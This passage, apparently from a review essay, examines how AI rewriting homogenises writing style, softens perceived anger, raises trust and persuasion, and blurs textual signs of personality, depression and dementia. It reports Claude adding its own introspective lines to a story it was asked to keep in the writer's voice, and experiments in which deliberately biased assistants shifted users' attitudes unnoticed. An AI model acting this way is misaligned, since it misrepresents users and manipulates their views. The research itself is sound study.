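One of the stories suggests a possible reason for the convergence. The writer saw a stranger on a chat server using the name "disgusting trash", got worried and sent a message. Claude's version added "Something inside me shifted" and several other lines of literary introspection. Claude seems to have treated the request to preserve the writer's voice as a request for more voice, and added its own. If it gave every story much the same voice, they would converge. Van Nuenen considers a similar explanation but has no direct evidence for it.

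### Richer texts and a shared vocabulary

In several of these results, individual texts become more varied internally while the collection becomes less varied. Wang and Spitz looked for this in vocabulary. They collected 819 English paragraphs of eight kinds, from novels to instruction manuals, most written before 2010. They rephrased each paragraph with four commercial writing tools, including Grammarly and Quillbot, and with six language models under five prompts.

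Grammarly reduced the total number of different words in the collection by only 0.7%, and each paragraph kept most of its vocabulary. The average fall was 2.5% across all four tools, compared with 10% across the language models. The language models varied widely. Qwen 2.5 cut the vocabulary by 29%, while DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash each increased it by nearly 5%. The three models that cut vocabulary most were small ones that anyone can download. They also shortened the texts, by as much as a quarter in one case, and shorter texts contain fewer different words.

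Gemini raised the vocabulary of the speeches by 16% and of the novels by 14%, but that of the whole collection by only 4.5%. The total should have grown more if Gemini had added different words to each kind of text. Wang and Spitz infer that the models move texts of every kind towards the words the models tend to use. A speech and a novel could then each gain in variety and still sound more alike.

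Another of their measures suggests that rewriting increases variety. A language model represents each word in a text as a vector, or list of numbers, and words used in similar ways have vectors that point in similar directions. After language models rewrote the texts, the vectors were further apart on average, which Wang and Spitz interpret as more variety in meaning. The effect came mainly from the small downloadable models, and GPT-4o mini and Gemini showed little of it on one of the two versions of the measure. This measure compares words rather than writers, so the result does not contradict the findings on style. But it shows that a study's conclusion about whether texts become more alike can depend on which differences it counts.

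### Whether less variety means less information

When texts become more alike, readers learn less about the writers only if the lost differences were informative. Some differences between letters come from typing slips or small phone keyboards, and readers may be better off without them.

An invented example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose a program scores the untidiness of tenants' letters. Part of the variance comes from lasting habits, such as Dan's dislike of apostrophes, and the rest comes from how the writer is on the day, such as tired or rushed. If the two parts are independent and each follows a bell curve, the score's mutual information with one of them is

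I = ½ log₂ (1 + S/N)

where S is the variance from the part the reader wants to know about and N is the variance from the other part. In the table, three assistants each cut the total variance by half.

| Letters | Variance from habit | Variance from the day | Information about habit (bits) | Information about the day (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Assistant that shrinks all differences equally | 2 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
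| Assistant that removes mostly habits | 1 | 4 | 0.16 | 1.16 |
| Assistant that removes mostly effects of the day | 4 | 1 | 1.16 | 0.16 |

A study of homogenisation would find the same 50% fall in variance for all three assistants, but readers lose nothing with the first. The second makes it harder for a landlord to tell whether Dan wrote the letter, but easier for a doctor to tell whether he is more tired than he was last month. The third does the reverse.

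The gains in the table apply only to the untidiness score, so they are consistent with the rule that rewriting cannot add information. To separate the writer's habits from the effects of the day, the assistant must have used other evidence in the draft, which a careful enough reader could also have used.

Van Nuenen's results suggest that a narrower spread is a poor guide to how traceable real texts remain. By his overall measure, GPT-5.4 and Gemini made the stories more alike by the same modest amount, yet he matched far more of GPT-5.4's rewrites to their originals. Part of that gap may come from Gemini shifting the stories further in a common direction. Predictability is no better a guide, since GPT-5.4's rewrites were the easiest to match and also the easiest for an older model, GPT-2, to predict word by word.

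Texts can also become more alike and still carry a personal trace. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to write texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. The participants wrote some alone, and for the others they gave a model their notes and edited its draft to sound like themselves. The researchers compared the results using a program that learns to place texts by the same author close together.

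The edited texts were much more alike than the ones people had written alone. Each was closer to its editor's own unassisted writing than to anyone else's unassisted writing, but it was closer still to other participants' edited texts. A reader who compared only the edited texts might therefore find the writers hard to tell apart, though someone who already knew a participant's writing would have more evidence of who had edited a text. But these participants spent at least two minutes per text trying to restore their own style, whereas those in Röttger and colleagues' experiment usually left the AI version unchanged.

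Sourati and colleagues' figures also suggest that rewriting can reduce variance and information about the writer by very different amounts. Rewriting removed up to half of the variance in complexity, but programs that predict writers' personal traits lost an average of only six percentage points of accuracy, and training mismatch may account for part of that loss. Researchers would need several texts by each writer from different days to measure how much of the lost variance came from lasting habits and how much from the writer's state at the time.

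## Emotion and opinion: how writers come across after rewriting

Few readers notice sentence length or the share of function words, but they do notice whether a writer seems angry, hopeful or sure of the facts, and they act on those impressions. Two large studies from 2026 examined how AI changes these impressions and the opinions people express. In one, AI help made writers seem less angry but more extreme. In the other, AI models put more negative words into students' essays, and the people who relied most on AI wrote more neutral essays. These results seem to conflict mostly because the studies measured different things.

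### What readers thought of the same writers

Röttger and colleagues asked 1,501 British writers for their opinions on three political proposals each, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. The writers usually accepted an AI version of their paragraph without editing it. The researchers also recruited 10,017 readers, who weren't told that AI might be involved. Each reader rated ten paragraphs on 29 qualities of the text or its writer. The unaided paragraphs and the AI versions came from the same people, so any consistent difference in the ratings must come from the text. The main analysis left out the 16% of AI versions that writers liked less than their own paragraph, because people would be unlikely to send them. Including them didn't change the overall result.

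Readers' impressions shifted on all 29 qualities. On scales from 0 to 100, AI made writers seem more optimistic (+9.5), more confident (+7.4) and more extreme in their opinions (+4.3), and less angry (−3.2). Readers also saw about 9 points more hope, 4 points more excitement and 3 points less disgust, while fear hardly changed. The paragraphs seemed about 23 points more informative and 9 points clearer.

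After rewriting, the odds that a reader placed a writer in a higher education bracket rose about fivefold, and the odds of a higher income bracket rose more than fourfold. Readers were also much more likely to assume the writer was a native English speaker. Dan might welcome this, since a landlord who thinks he is educated may be slower to dismiss him. But if he were applying to a hardship fund, seeming richer could count against him.

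The three models in the study (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o) changed readers' impressions by almost the same amount on average, and no two produced significant shifts in opposite directions. They also made writers seem more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities. For instance, the standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points, a drop of about 28% in variance. So rewriting homogenises readers' impressions of writers as well as the stylistic features that programs measure.

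Röttger and colleagues compared readers' ratings with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI assistance made readers' impressions less accurate. So these shifts don't seem to be improvements overall, even though many people are more confident or more hopeful than their prose suggests. People don't judge themselves perfectly, but the study used the same self-ratings to assess impressions from paragraphs with and without AI assistance, so errors in them are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

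### Trust and persuasion

In June 2026 Röttger and colleagues tested whether the new impressions change what readers do. They gave 802 new readers 20 pence for each of four paragraphs and let them pass any part of it to the paragraph's author. Readers understood that the money would triple and that the author could then send some back, so the amount they passed on measured their trust in the author. In fact, the researchers paid everyone a fixed return. On average, readers passed on 1.56p more, about 8% of the 20p, when the paragraph was an AI version.

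Readers had no good reason to trust the writer of one version more than the writer of the other, because each pair of paragraphs, one unaided and one AI-assisted, came from the same person on the same topic.

Another 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a political proposal on a 100-point scale before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI versions moved them 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than the writers' own paragraphs did. The effect on one reader is small, but it could add up if many people in a public debate use the same few assistants.

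Both experiments used 200 pairs in which the AI version had changed readers' impressions most and 200 in which it had changed them least. Almost all the advantage came from the pairs with large changes.

| Advantage of the AI version | All pairs | Impressions changed least | Impressions changed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money passed to the author (out of 20p) | 1.56p | 0.58p | 2.49p |
| Extra change in the reader's opinion (points) | 1.41 | None detected | 2.87 |

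Röttger and colleagues conclude that the effects come from distortion, and that AI help has little effect on trust or persuasion when it doesn't change readers' impressions of the writer. The way they chose the pairs allows a more benign explanation. Ratings are likely to differ most where the writer's own paragraph was weak, because an assistant can do little to improve a clear, well-argued one. The gains in trust and persuasion may therefore be what any competent editor would have achieved for a struggling writer. The result for the reader is much the same, since the text no longer shows that the writer struggled.

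Ordinary polishing probably doesn't produce effects of this size. In both experiments, the AI wrote from bullet points, which shifted impressions about twice as much as rewriting a full paragraph did. Readers also believed they were reading another participant's own words. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) describes an experiment in which 261 people judged fictitious authors, across six kinds of writing, before and after learning how much AI had written. Their reactions depended on the amount of AI text, how much effort they thought the author had made, and how emotional the occasion was. For example, Mr Hale might feel insulted by an AI-polished apology but not mind an AI-polished repair request.

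### What models did to students' essays

Röttger and colleagues compared AI text with what a person had already written. Abdulhai and colleagues could compare AI revisions with the writers' own, using 86 student essays on self-driving cars. Each student had revised their essay without AI after reading an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to see how far each model's revision differed from the student's.

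The students kept most of their wording, and their revisions typically changed the share of any word class, such as nouns or pronouns, by less than 5%. When the researchers asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40–60%, including many of the first-person ones, and raised adjectives by 57–90%. The models also drew more on statistics and logic, and less on personal experience, than the students did.

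The paper reports that even "minimal" edits had large effects, including a 31–56% fall in pronouns. However, the prompt for these edits told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. Few people would call that minimal, and a model that followed the instruction would be bound to change a good deal.

The grammar edits are a fairer test of light editing, although this prompt also left the model some room. The paper describes the instruction as fixing errors without changing content, but the prompt only asked the model to revise the essay for grammar. To measure changes in meaning, the researchers turned each draft and revision into a vector, as Wang and Spitz did with single words, and calculated the distance between the two vectors. On one version of this measure, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved the essays by an average of 0.042 with the expert's comments and 0.013 without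 them. Gemini's edits showed a similar drop. Grammar edits do shift meaning, but most of the reported shift came from the comments.

An average like this can't show whether anyone's conclusion changed. One student argued firmly against self-driving cars, and the table shows how different versions of the essay state its conclusion. GPT-5 mini wrote all three AI versions.

| Version | Verdict in the last paragraph |
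|---|---|
| Student's draft | "more of a hindrance to society than a help" |
| Student's own revision | The same sentence, unchanged |
| AI edit for grammar | "more of a hindrance than a help in the near term" |
| AI rewrite at a similar length | The cars "present serious trade-offs" |
| AI general revision | The risks "outweigh the advantages" |

Depending on the prompt, the same model weakened one student's opinion or made it more prominent. The rewrite at a similar length replaced the student's verdict with a balanced view that mentioned real benefits for some groups, and a reader would probably think the student was undecided. The grammar edit kept the verdict but limited it to the near term, and it added a call for continued testing that isn't in the draft. The general revision moved the verdict into the opening paragraph and organised the whole essay around it.

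### Emotion words and perceived emotion

Abdulhai and colleagues also counted words from the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a list that links English words to eight emotions and marks them as positive or negative. When the models made a general revision, positive words became 37–54% more frequent and negative words 24–38% more frequent. The students' own revisions changed these frequencies by less than about 5%. The increase in negative words contrasts with the other study, in which readers saw less anger.

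The two results are compatible because word-list programs count emotional words, and people convey much of their emotion without them. Any landlord would hear the anger in Dan's sharpest line, "you were quick enough putting the rent up", but it contains no insult or word for anger, and "quick" might even count as positive. The polished letter contains "grateful" and "kind", so a program that counts positive words might well score it as more emotional than the draft.

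The opposite happens with the car essays. GPT-5 mini's general revision of the hostile essay warned of cyberattacks and of systems that "fail catastrophically". These words would raise a count of negative or fearful vocabulary, but a reader wouldn't necessarily think that a writer discussing dangers was afraid.

A net score, which weighs positive tone against negative, can give a third result. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had older models such as Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 improve several collections of argumentative texts, including essays from the same source that Abdulhai and colleagues used. Their sentiment program scored all the English collections as more negative after rewriting, though not necessarily negative overall, and a set of short German texts as much more positive.

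Differences between the models may explain part of this, but net scores can also diverge when an assistant treats every essay the same way. Suppose it always increases positive words by 45% and negative words by 30%. An upbeat essay with 8 positive and 4 negative words per hundred would end up with 11.6 and 5.2, so its net score would rise from 4 to 6.4. A gloomy essay with 4 positive and 8 negative words per hundred would end up with 5.8 and 10.4, so its net score would fall from −4 to −4.6.

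The tone of a work email can also change while the facts stay the same. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a game in which players act as a human resources officer and write emails about awkward situations, such as refusing a new employee a private office. An AI model scored more than 600 emails by people and models for empathy and formality, and the researchers checked its scores against human ratings. AI emails were mostly warm and formal. The players' emails varied much more, and some were curt or dismissive. The researchers noticed that some of these conveyed the annoyance players felt after repeatedly failing the same task.

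The models' rewrites moved the players' emails towards the same warm, formal tone, and the emails that started furthest from it moved the most. Recipients would have had trouble telling the irritated players from the patient ones. This helped the players, at least with the AI judge that decided whether an email had worked. People writing alone succeeded 23.5% of the time, and a model's rewrite did better in most cases. In the office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded 40% of the time when they wrote the email themselves and almost always when they rewrote a person's.

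Asking an assistant to preserve the anger in a message may not be enough. Nguyen and colleagues told another model, Qwen 3 30B, to make AI-written emails cold and informal, and it failed until they showed it examples written by people. Even then, it was much worse at predicting people's curt emails than its own. They point out that a customer fighting a bureaucracy may need a strongly worded complaint to get a result, which is roughly Dan's position after nine days without a boiler.

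The table sets the measures side by side.

| Study | What it measured | Change after AI wrote or revised the text |
|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Emotion that readers perceive in the writer | More hope and excitement, less anger and disgust |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Frequency of emotion words | More positive and more negative words |
| Huber and Niklaus | Balance of positive and negative tone | English texts more negative, short German texts more positive |
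| Nguyen and colleagues | Empathy and formality, as scored by a model | Warmer and more formal, and closer to a common tone |

"Flattened affect" is a useful summary of these findings if it means that readers perceive smaller differences in emotion between people after rewriting than they would have perceived from the people's own drafts. The psychiatric term "flat affect" describes a patient who shows little emotion of any kind, which doesn't fit the AI paragraphs, because readers saw more hope and excitement in them than before. A batch of letters can become more cheerful on average even as the perceived emotional differences between their writers shrink.

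The definition also identifies the loss that matters most to a downstream system, because Mr Hale could allow for a uniform fall in anger but not for a furious tenant and a mildly annoyed one now sounding alike. The average fall of 3.2 points in perceived anger is little help in judging whether such differences shrank, because calm writers had hardly any anger to lose. If the political paragraphs changed as the emails did, with the most extreme tones moving furthest, the angriest writers will have lost much more than the average. To test this, researchers would need to report the change separately for writers who started out angry.

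### More neutral or more extreme

In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use as they liked. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was about 69% higher among heavy users of the assistant than among people who wrote without it. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, the share for heavy users would have been about 51%.

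The trial assigned access at random, but the participants decided how heavily to use the assistant. Only 27 of the 55 became heavy users, and another 12 refused to let it write any of their essay. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let the assistant write for them, in which case some of the extra neutrality was their own. Comparing all 55 with the 45 would avoid this problem, but it would also dilute any effect of heavy use.

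The published conversations show two ways a neutral essay came about. One participant gave the assistant the thesis that people need some money for their basic needs but that "true happiness cannot be solved with just money", so the balance came from the participant. Another asked whether money leads to happiness, then asked for an objective opening, a more subjective passage and a conclusion. This participant never took a side in the conversation, so the model had no opinion to preserve and surveyed both sides.

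Röttger and colleagues always gave their models the writer's position, even if only as a number showing how far the writer agreed. A model told that the writer's agreement is 80 out of 100 can argue fluently for that side in 100 words and leave out the hesitation that kept the writer from choosing 100. The researchers found the shift towards extremity most pronounced when the model received bullet points. This may be because people list their reasons and leave out their doubts, though the study didn't test this explanation.

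The topics probably mattered too. "It depends" is a good answer to the question about money and happiness, and several people who wrote without AI gave some version of it. It is a less natural answer to whether Britain should make vaccination compulsory.

The two ways of measuring opinion can also give opposite results for the same texts. Suppose four people hold positions of 40, 40, 60 and 60 on a scale where 50 is neutral, and their assistants' rewrites express positions of 20, 50, 50 and 80. The average distance from neutral rises from 10 to 15 points, so the writers look more extreme. But the share of neutral texts rises from none to half, so they also look more neutral. Röttger and colleagues reported averages and Abdulhai and colleagues reported the share of neutral essays, so each team could in principle have found the other's result in its own data.

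Writers may seem more extreme after AI rewriting partly because their writing is clearer. Readers who thought a writer more extreme also tended to think the writer more confident (a correlation of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match) and clearer (0.52). Muddled writing can make a strong opinion seem moderate, and clarifying it may reveal how strongly the writer felt all along. But clarity can't fully explain how AI changed readers' impressions of writers, because clearer writing should have made those impressions more accurate, and overall they became less accurate.

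The most likely explanation is that an assistant argues for a position when it is given one and weighs both sides when it is given only a question. But this does not always happen. Under one prompt, a model that had the full draft of the hostile car essay still turned the essay's verdict into a trade-off. A proper test would keep the topic and the measure the same and vary only whether the model knows what the writer thinks.

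If the account is right, a tenant who gives the assistant a full draft is less likely to sound undecided than one who asks it what to say about a broken boiler. But his letter may still misrepresent him. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study came across as having stronger opinions and less anger, an unusual combination in someone with a grievance. A reader who judges how much people care about an issue by how angry they sound could underestimate how much these writers care.

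### Whether approval makes an opinion the writer's own

Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions, but the writers had read the AI paragraphs and could have changed any word. If someone reads a text and agrees to send it, the opinion in it is arguably theirs, even if an AI chose the words.

Ordinary practice supports this. A minister is responsible for a speech that an adviser wrote, and a client is bound by a letter that a solicitor drafted. An unaided draft is not necessarily closer to the writer's true opinion either, because people often work out what they think as they write. One student in the car study first wrote an essay that weighed both sides and ended on a wary note. After the expert's comments, and with no help from AI, the student plainly opposed the spread of self-driving cars. Nobody would say that this revision distorted the first draft. Many of the writers in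 Röttger and colleagues' study likewise felt that the AI paragraph expressed their opinion better than their own had.

The same student's essay also gives grounds for an objection. GPT-5 mini's general revision of the first draft supported continued development of the cars and their careful introduction, but kept the line that the writer wouldn't buy one. The student's own revision moved towards opposition. Both versions fit the draft reasonably well, and the student might have approved either. Approving one version can't show which way a person leans if they would also have approved another that leans differently.

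Writers also approve AI rewrites readily. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study rated how acceptable they would find various effects of AI on their writing, from 0 to 100. They gave an average of 81 to seeming clearer and only 35 to seeming more extreme. Most then accepted paragraphs that, on average, made them seem both clearer and more extreme. In a later experiment, warnings about such effects made no detectable difference to how often people edited. Writers may have decided that the added clarity mattered more to them than seeming more extreme. They may also have been unable to see the problem, since it is much harder to notice that a paragraph sounds 5 points too sure than to tell whether it is for or against a policy.

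Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how people come to accept an assistant's ideas. They analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about the effects of social media while an assistant suggested continuations that were deliberately designed to favour one side. They also interviewed 19 other writers, replaying each person's session on screen. The suggestions appeared after about two seconds without typing, often before the writers had finished thinking. Writers then tended to consider whether they agreed with the suggestion rather than what they had been going to say. Topics from the suggestions appeared in the finished texts even when the researchers excluded wording people had accepted directly. The writers didn't notice this influence and felt fully in control because they could always edit.

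That study covered help during writing, from a biased assistant built on the much older GPT-3. An assistant should have less influence on what people say when they paste in a finished draft, because they have already done the thinking. But participants felt in control because they could edit the text, as people who polish finished drafts also can, and that feeling was a poor guide to whether the assistant had influenced the text.

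An assistant can also change what people think. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote with biased suggestions. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Someone influenced in this way may sincerely approve a text that matches what they now believe but is a poor record of what they believed before they started writing.

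Both answers are partly right, because approving a text can make its writer responsible for it without showing what the writer thinks. If Dan sends the polished letter, Mr Hale can fairly hold him to every word, including the offer to wait for a convenient moment. Responsibility would mean little if people could disown a letter by blaming their software. But Mr Hale shouldn't treat the letter as good evidence of how patient Dan is or how he will behave if another week passes. Dan checked that it asked for a repair date but may never have considered what it implied about his patience.

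A writer's approval of a rewrite is therefore fairly good evidence of which side the writer is on, since most people would notice a paragraph that argued against them. The two versions of the student's essay show that it can fail when the writer is torn. Approval is much weaker evidence of how strongly the writer holds the view or what the writer feels about it. A council that wants to count how many tenants oppose a rent rise could probably rely on polished letters. If it wants to know how angry they are, it should ask them or read what they wrote before the assistant changed it.

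## Personality, mental health and cognition: what can still be inferred

Asking people about themselves works less well when they don't know the answer or would rather not give it. Someone in the early stages of dementia may not have noticed any change, and a depressed patient may tell her doctor that she is fine. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of such conditions in ordinary writing. If an AI assistant changes those signs before anyone reads the text, the reader may miss or misread them.

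### How programs infer traits and states

Programs try to infer both traits that last for years, such as personality, and states that may pass within weeks, such as a low mood. Some programs count words from fixed lists. One of the most widely used, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), measures the share of a text made up of categories such as pronouns, emotion words and words about the future. Researchers then check whether these shares correlate with people's answers to questionnaires. *Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024) cites an early study of 1,203 psychology students, in which those who used more negative-emotion words tended to score higher on neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel low. Other programs instead learn from examples which features of a text predict a trait.

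Single markers are weak even in text written without AI. *Secret Keepers* tested 120 possible links between word categories and personality, so it set a strict threshold to avoid chance findings. With 2,348 essays, a correlation of about 0.07 would still pass. Such a correlation accounts for about half of one per cent of the differences between people and provides less than a hundredth of a bit of information about any one writer.

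Markers of mental health also vary with the kind of text. In *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression*, 218 adults provided eight kinds of text, and the researchers compared LIWC's counts with the symptoms participants reported. No linguistic feature was consistently associated with depression or anxiety. Programs that combined many features did little better, and their predictions were only weakly related to participants' actual symptom scores.

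Analysing more text can help. *Survey and Experiments on Mental Disorder Detection via Social Media* (2025) reports that a single post can be an unreliable guide to depression, so many researchers now analyse all of a user's posts together. Asking people questions also has limits. In a study described by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, GPT-4 interviewed people about their personality. Its ratings had a correlation of at most 0.443 with standard measures, which accounts for about a fifth of the differences between people.

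If a marker carries little information about the writer, rewriting it loses little. Rewriting could lose more information by weakening many such clues at once, because trained programs rely on combinations of them.

### Six traits before and after rewriting

Sourati and colleagues tested such programs on four collections of texts by people whose traits were known: speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, stream-of-consciousness essays by 2,348 people, Facebook posts by 2,691 users, and responses to news stories by 57 people. They trained several types of program on original texts, then had them sort other originals, and AI-rewritten versions of those originals, into groups such as Republican and Democrat, or high and low empathy.

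The researchers scored the programs by F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of real cases that the program flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At the tenants' charity, 40% of the filter's flags were correct and its recall was 60%, so its F1 was 48 out of 100. When the assistant's repairs cut recall to 12%, F1 fell to 18. Sourati and colleagues calculated F1 for each group and averaged the results, so a program couldn't score well by always choosing the same group. The last column of the table shows how much of each program's advantage over guessing disappeared.

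| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 35.1 | 26.0 | 24.4 | 85% |
| Moral values | 64.0 | 57.8 | 52.1 | 52% |
| Empathy | 65.7 | 60.3 | 54.1 | 47% |
| Political party | 66.4 | 59.1 | 49.0 | 42% |
| Personality | 65.8 | 60.2 | 51.4 | 39% |
| Gender | 69.4 | 62.3 | 49.5 | 36% |

The average loss was about six points, a figure Nature Asia also gives for the published study. The programs were only modestly better than guessing before the rewriting, so it removed between a third and a half of their advantage for most traits, and nearly all of it for age.

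The programs' mistakes were consistent, which suggests that training mismatch caused some of this loss. After rewriting, the programs classified too many writers as older, Democratic, or low in empathy. This could happen if, for example, a program had learned that older members of Congress speak more formally and an assistant then made every speech more formal. A program trained on rewritten speeches could allow for that. The researchers also kept only programs that beat guessing on the original texts. Some may have done so by luck and would have tended to do worse on any other version of the texts.

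In 2024, Sourati and colleagues reported a milder result from the same four collections. Predictive power fell slightly, and the falls were rarely statistically significant. The two results may differ mainly because of how the studies tested for significance. The earlier study tested each combination of program, AI model and prompt separately, under a strict threshold. The later one pooled between about 800 and 7,700 comparisons per trait, which is enough to make even a small fall statistically significant.

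The later study also examined which word categories still went with which traits after rewriting. The table gives some of the links it highlights.

| Trait | Links that survived | Links that faded |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Negative-emotion words, pronouns | None highlighted |
| Extraversion | Positive-emotion words, social words | Pronouns, negative-emotion words |
| Openness | "I", swearing | Long words |
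| Age | "We" | Words about the future |
| Loyalty | Words about family | Words about friends |
| Gender | Social words, anxiety words | Negative-emotion words |

Knowing how an assistant changes the use of a category of words isn't enough to predict whether that category will still correlate with a trait. After rewriting, pronouns no longer indicated extraversion but still indicated neuroticism. The table records only whether each correlation passed a strict test, so one that seems to have disappeared may have dropped only slightly, from just above the threshold to just below it.

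### Depression and suicide risk

Programs have detected depression most successfully in longer texts by people with a clinical diagnosis. Kuzmin, Strepetov and colleagues (2024), in *Mental Disorders Detection in the Era of Large Language Models*, used 557 Russian essays on the theme "Myself, others, world", 110 of them by patients with depression. A language model trained on some of the essays identified the depressed writers in the rest with an F1 of 81, and a simpler program using measures of grammar and vocabulary reached 77. The best earlier result on social media messages, using a questionnaire instead of a diagnosis, was 65. The essays may make the task look easier than it is, because patients and healthy volunteers can differ in more than their mood.

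Emotional tone is one of the features of writing that can signal a person's mental health. In *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, people rated how positive or negative each participant's nine written answers were, and the ratings predicted how the participant's depressive symptoms would change. ChatGPT's ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with the human ones. AI rewriting changes tone, at least in political paragraphs, where Röttger and colleagues found that readers saw more hope and optimism in the AI versions. If an assistant changed the gloomiest answers most, patients who were getting worse would be harder to tell from the others.

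Frequent use of "I" is perhaps the best-known marker of depression, although the trial with 218 adults gives little reason to rely on it. Van Nuenen and Abdulhai and colleagues both found that assistants also reduce the use of "I", so a program that screens for depression by counting it would miss some people it used to flag unless its threshold were lowered.

What people write about themselves seems to matter a good deal for detecting suicide risk. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* describes how Lho and colleagues tested programs on unfinished sentences that hospital patients had completed. They measured the chance that a program would rank a random patient at risk above a random patient not at risk, where guessing gives 50%. The best figure was 84% for depression but only 73% for suicide risk. Sentences about how patients saw themselves were the most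 informative.

Sourati and colleagues warn that homogenised writing could make depression and suicidal thoughts harder to detect, but none of the six traits they studied is a mental illness. The closest is neuroticism, which was still linked to negative-emotion words after rewriting. Nobody appears to have published a study testing whether depression or suicide risk can be detected in AI-rewritten text. The claim that rewriting masks these conditions is inferred from changes in tone and wording, and it may be wrong.

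### What people say outright

Rewriting usually keeps the main content of a text, so an explicit statement of distress may well survive when subtler signs don't. If a person writes "I don't want to be alive any more", a reader has little need to count pronouns to recognise the distress. One student in the essay collection wrote of feeling "a little relieved and tired". When asked for the best grammar and syntax, an assistant changed this to a mixture of relief and fatigue, which means much the same thing.

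Privacy research suggests that paraphrasing often leaves clues about the writer in place. In *Beyond PII* (2025), people tried to rewrite comments so that an AI model could no longer infer personal facts about the writer. Most of them paraphrased, but only 37% of the paraphrases worked, and the others often failed because they kept the clue. A comment that mentions shakshuka, for example, can hint at where its writer was born however it is worded. Signs of hopelessness might also survive rewording if the writer describes giving away possessions or seeing no point in next year.

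Programs also do better when people talk directly about the condition. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* also describes a study by Ohse and colleagues in which a model estimated the severity of social anxiety from interviews. The model's estimates correlated at 0.79 with a standard questionnaire.

But whether an assistant keeps a statement can depend on what the user asks for. Dan's draft said "im just so tired of this", and the professional version left it out because people don't usually say that in a formal letter to a landlord. An assistant may also keep a statement but make an important detail vague. The tired student wrote that it had been raining for ten days, which the two AI versions changed to "continuously" and "the past few days". A doctor would want the exact number if the student had been describing ten days without sleep.

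Readers most need other signs of distress when the writer never mentions it. Diaries may still contain these signs, because people have little reason to polish them. In a study of personal diaries by Shin and colleagues, a model trained to detect depression classified 90% of cases correctly. Rewriting is more likely to remove signs of depression from emails and applications, where writers are probably already hiding their mood.

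### Shrinking vocabulary and dementia

Some of the evidence that dementia changes writing years before a diagnosis comes from novels. *Detecting Dementia Using Lexical Analysis* (Pattison, Begde and Wilcockson, 2026) summarises Le and colleagues' analysis of novels by Iris Murdoch, who had Alzheimer's disease, and Agatha Christie, who may have had it. Both writers' vocabulary shrank, and they repeated themselves more and used fewer nouns and more verbs. Murdoch's changes began around the age of 50. P. D. James, who published until she was 88 and showed no sign of dementia, kept a stable vocabulary.

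Pattison and colleagues examined 33 of Terry Pratchett's Discworld novels. Doctors diagnosed him in December 2007 with posterior cortical atrophy, usually a form of Alzheimer's disease. For each novel, the researchers divided the number of different adjectives by the total number of adjectives. The four novels they classed as written after the diagnosis fell below a cut-off of 0.227, while most of the earlier ones were above it. Seven earlier novels also fell below it, starting with *The Last Continent*, published nine years and seven months before the diagnosis.

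That date is less certain than it sounds. The ratio fell throughout Pratchett's career, so a cut-off that flags his last four novels would probably flag some earlier ones too, whatever caused the fall. The later novels were also about a third longer, and longer texts repeat more words, though the researchers still found a fall when they measured vocabulary in 100-word stretches. James's vocabulary stayed stable, which is evidence against ordinary ageing as the cause, but she is only one writer.

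Publishers presumably edited all these novels, so the decline seems to have remained visible after human editing. The effects of AI rewriting are harder to predict. It raised vocabulary diversity by about half in van Nuenen's experiment. But Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found only a small increase after AI editing, and some of the small models that Wang and Spitz tested reduced vocabulary. Depending on the assistant, rewriting could hide a decline, leave it visible or create the appearance of one. If a writer switched assistants, they might seem to lose or regain several years' worth of vocabulary in a week.

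Other possible signs of dementia are more exposed:

- Spelling mistakes may be an especially sensitive sign of Alzheimer's disease, according to *Development and Validation the Mobile Toolbox (MTB) Spelling Test*. Correcting them is among the first things an assistant does.
- People in the early stages of dementia tend to use fewer modifiers such as adjectives, as *Assessment of Language Impairments Towards Identifying Markers for Early Diagnosis* reports. The models in Abdulhai and colleagues' study added many adjectives to essays.
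- Pabst and Tagliamonte (2020), in *A Diary-Based Study of Language Use During Cognitive Decline*, followed one person's diaries from age 60 to 91. The diarist often left out "I", as in "Made cranberry muffins", but did so much less as the decline progressed. An assistant that restored every missing "I" would make the healthy entries look more like the later ones.

Evidence can come from the writing process as well as the final text. *Cognitive Writing Process Characteristics in Alzheimer’s Disease* suggests that the way people write could reveal something about their cognition. A keyboard that recorded pauses and corrections could keep this evidence even if an assistant then rewrote every sentence.

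### Dementia detection on rewritten speech

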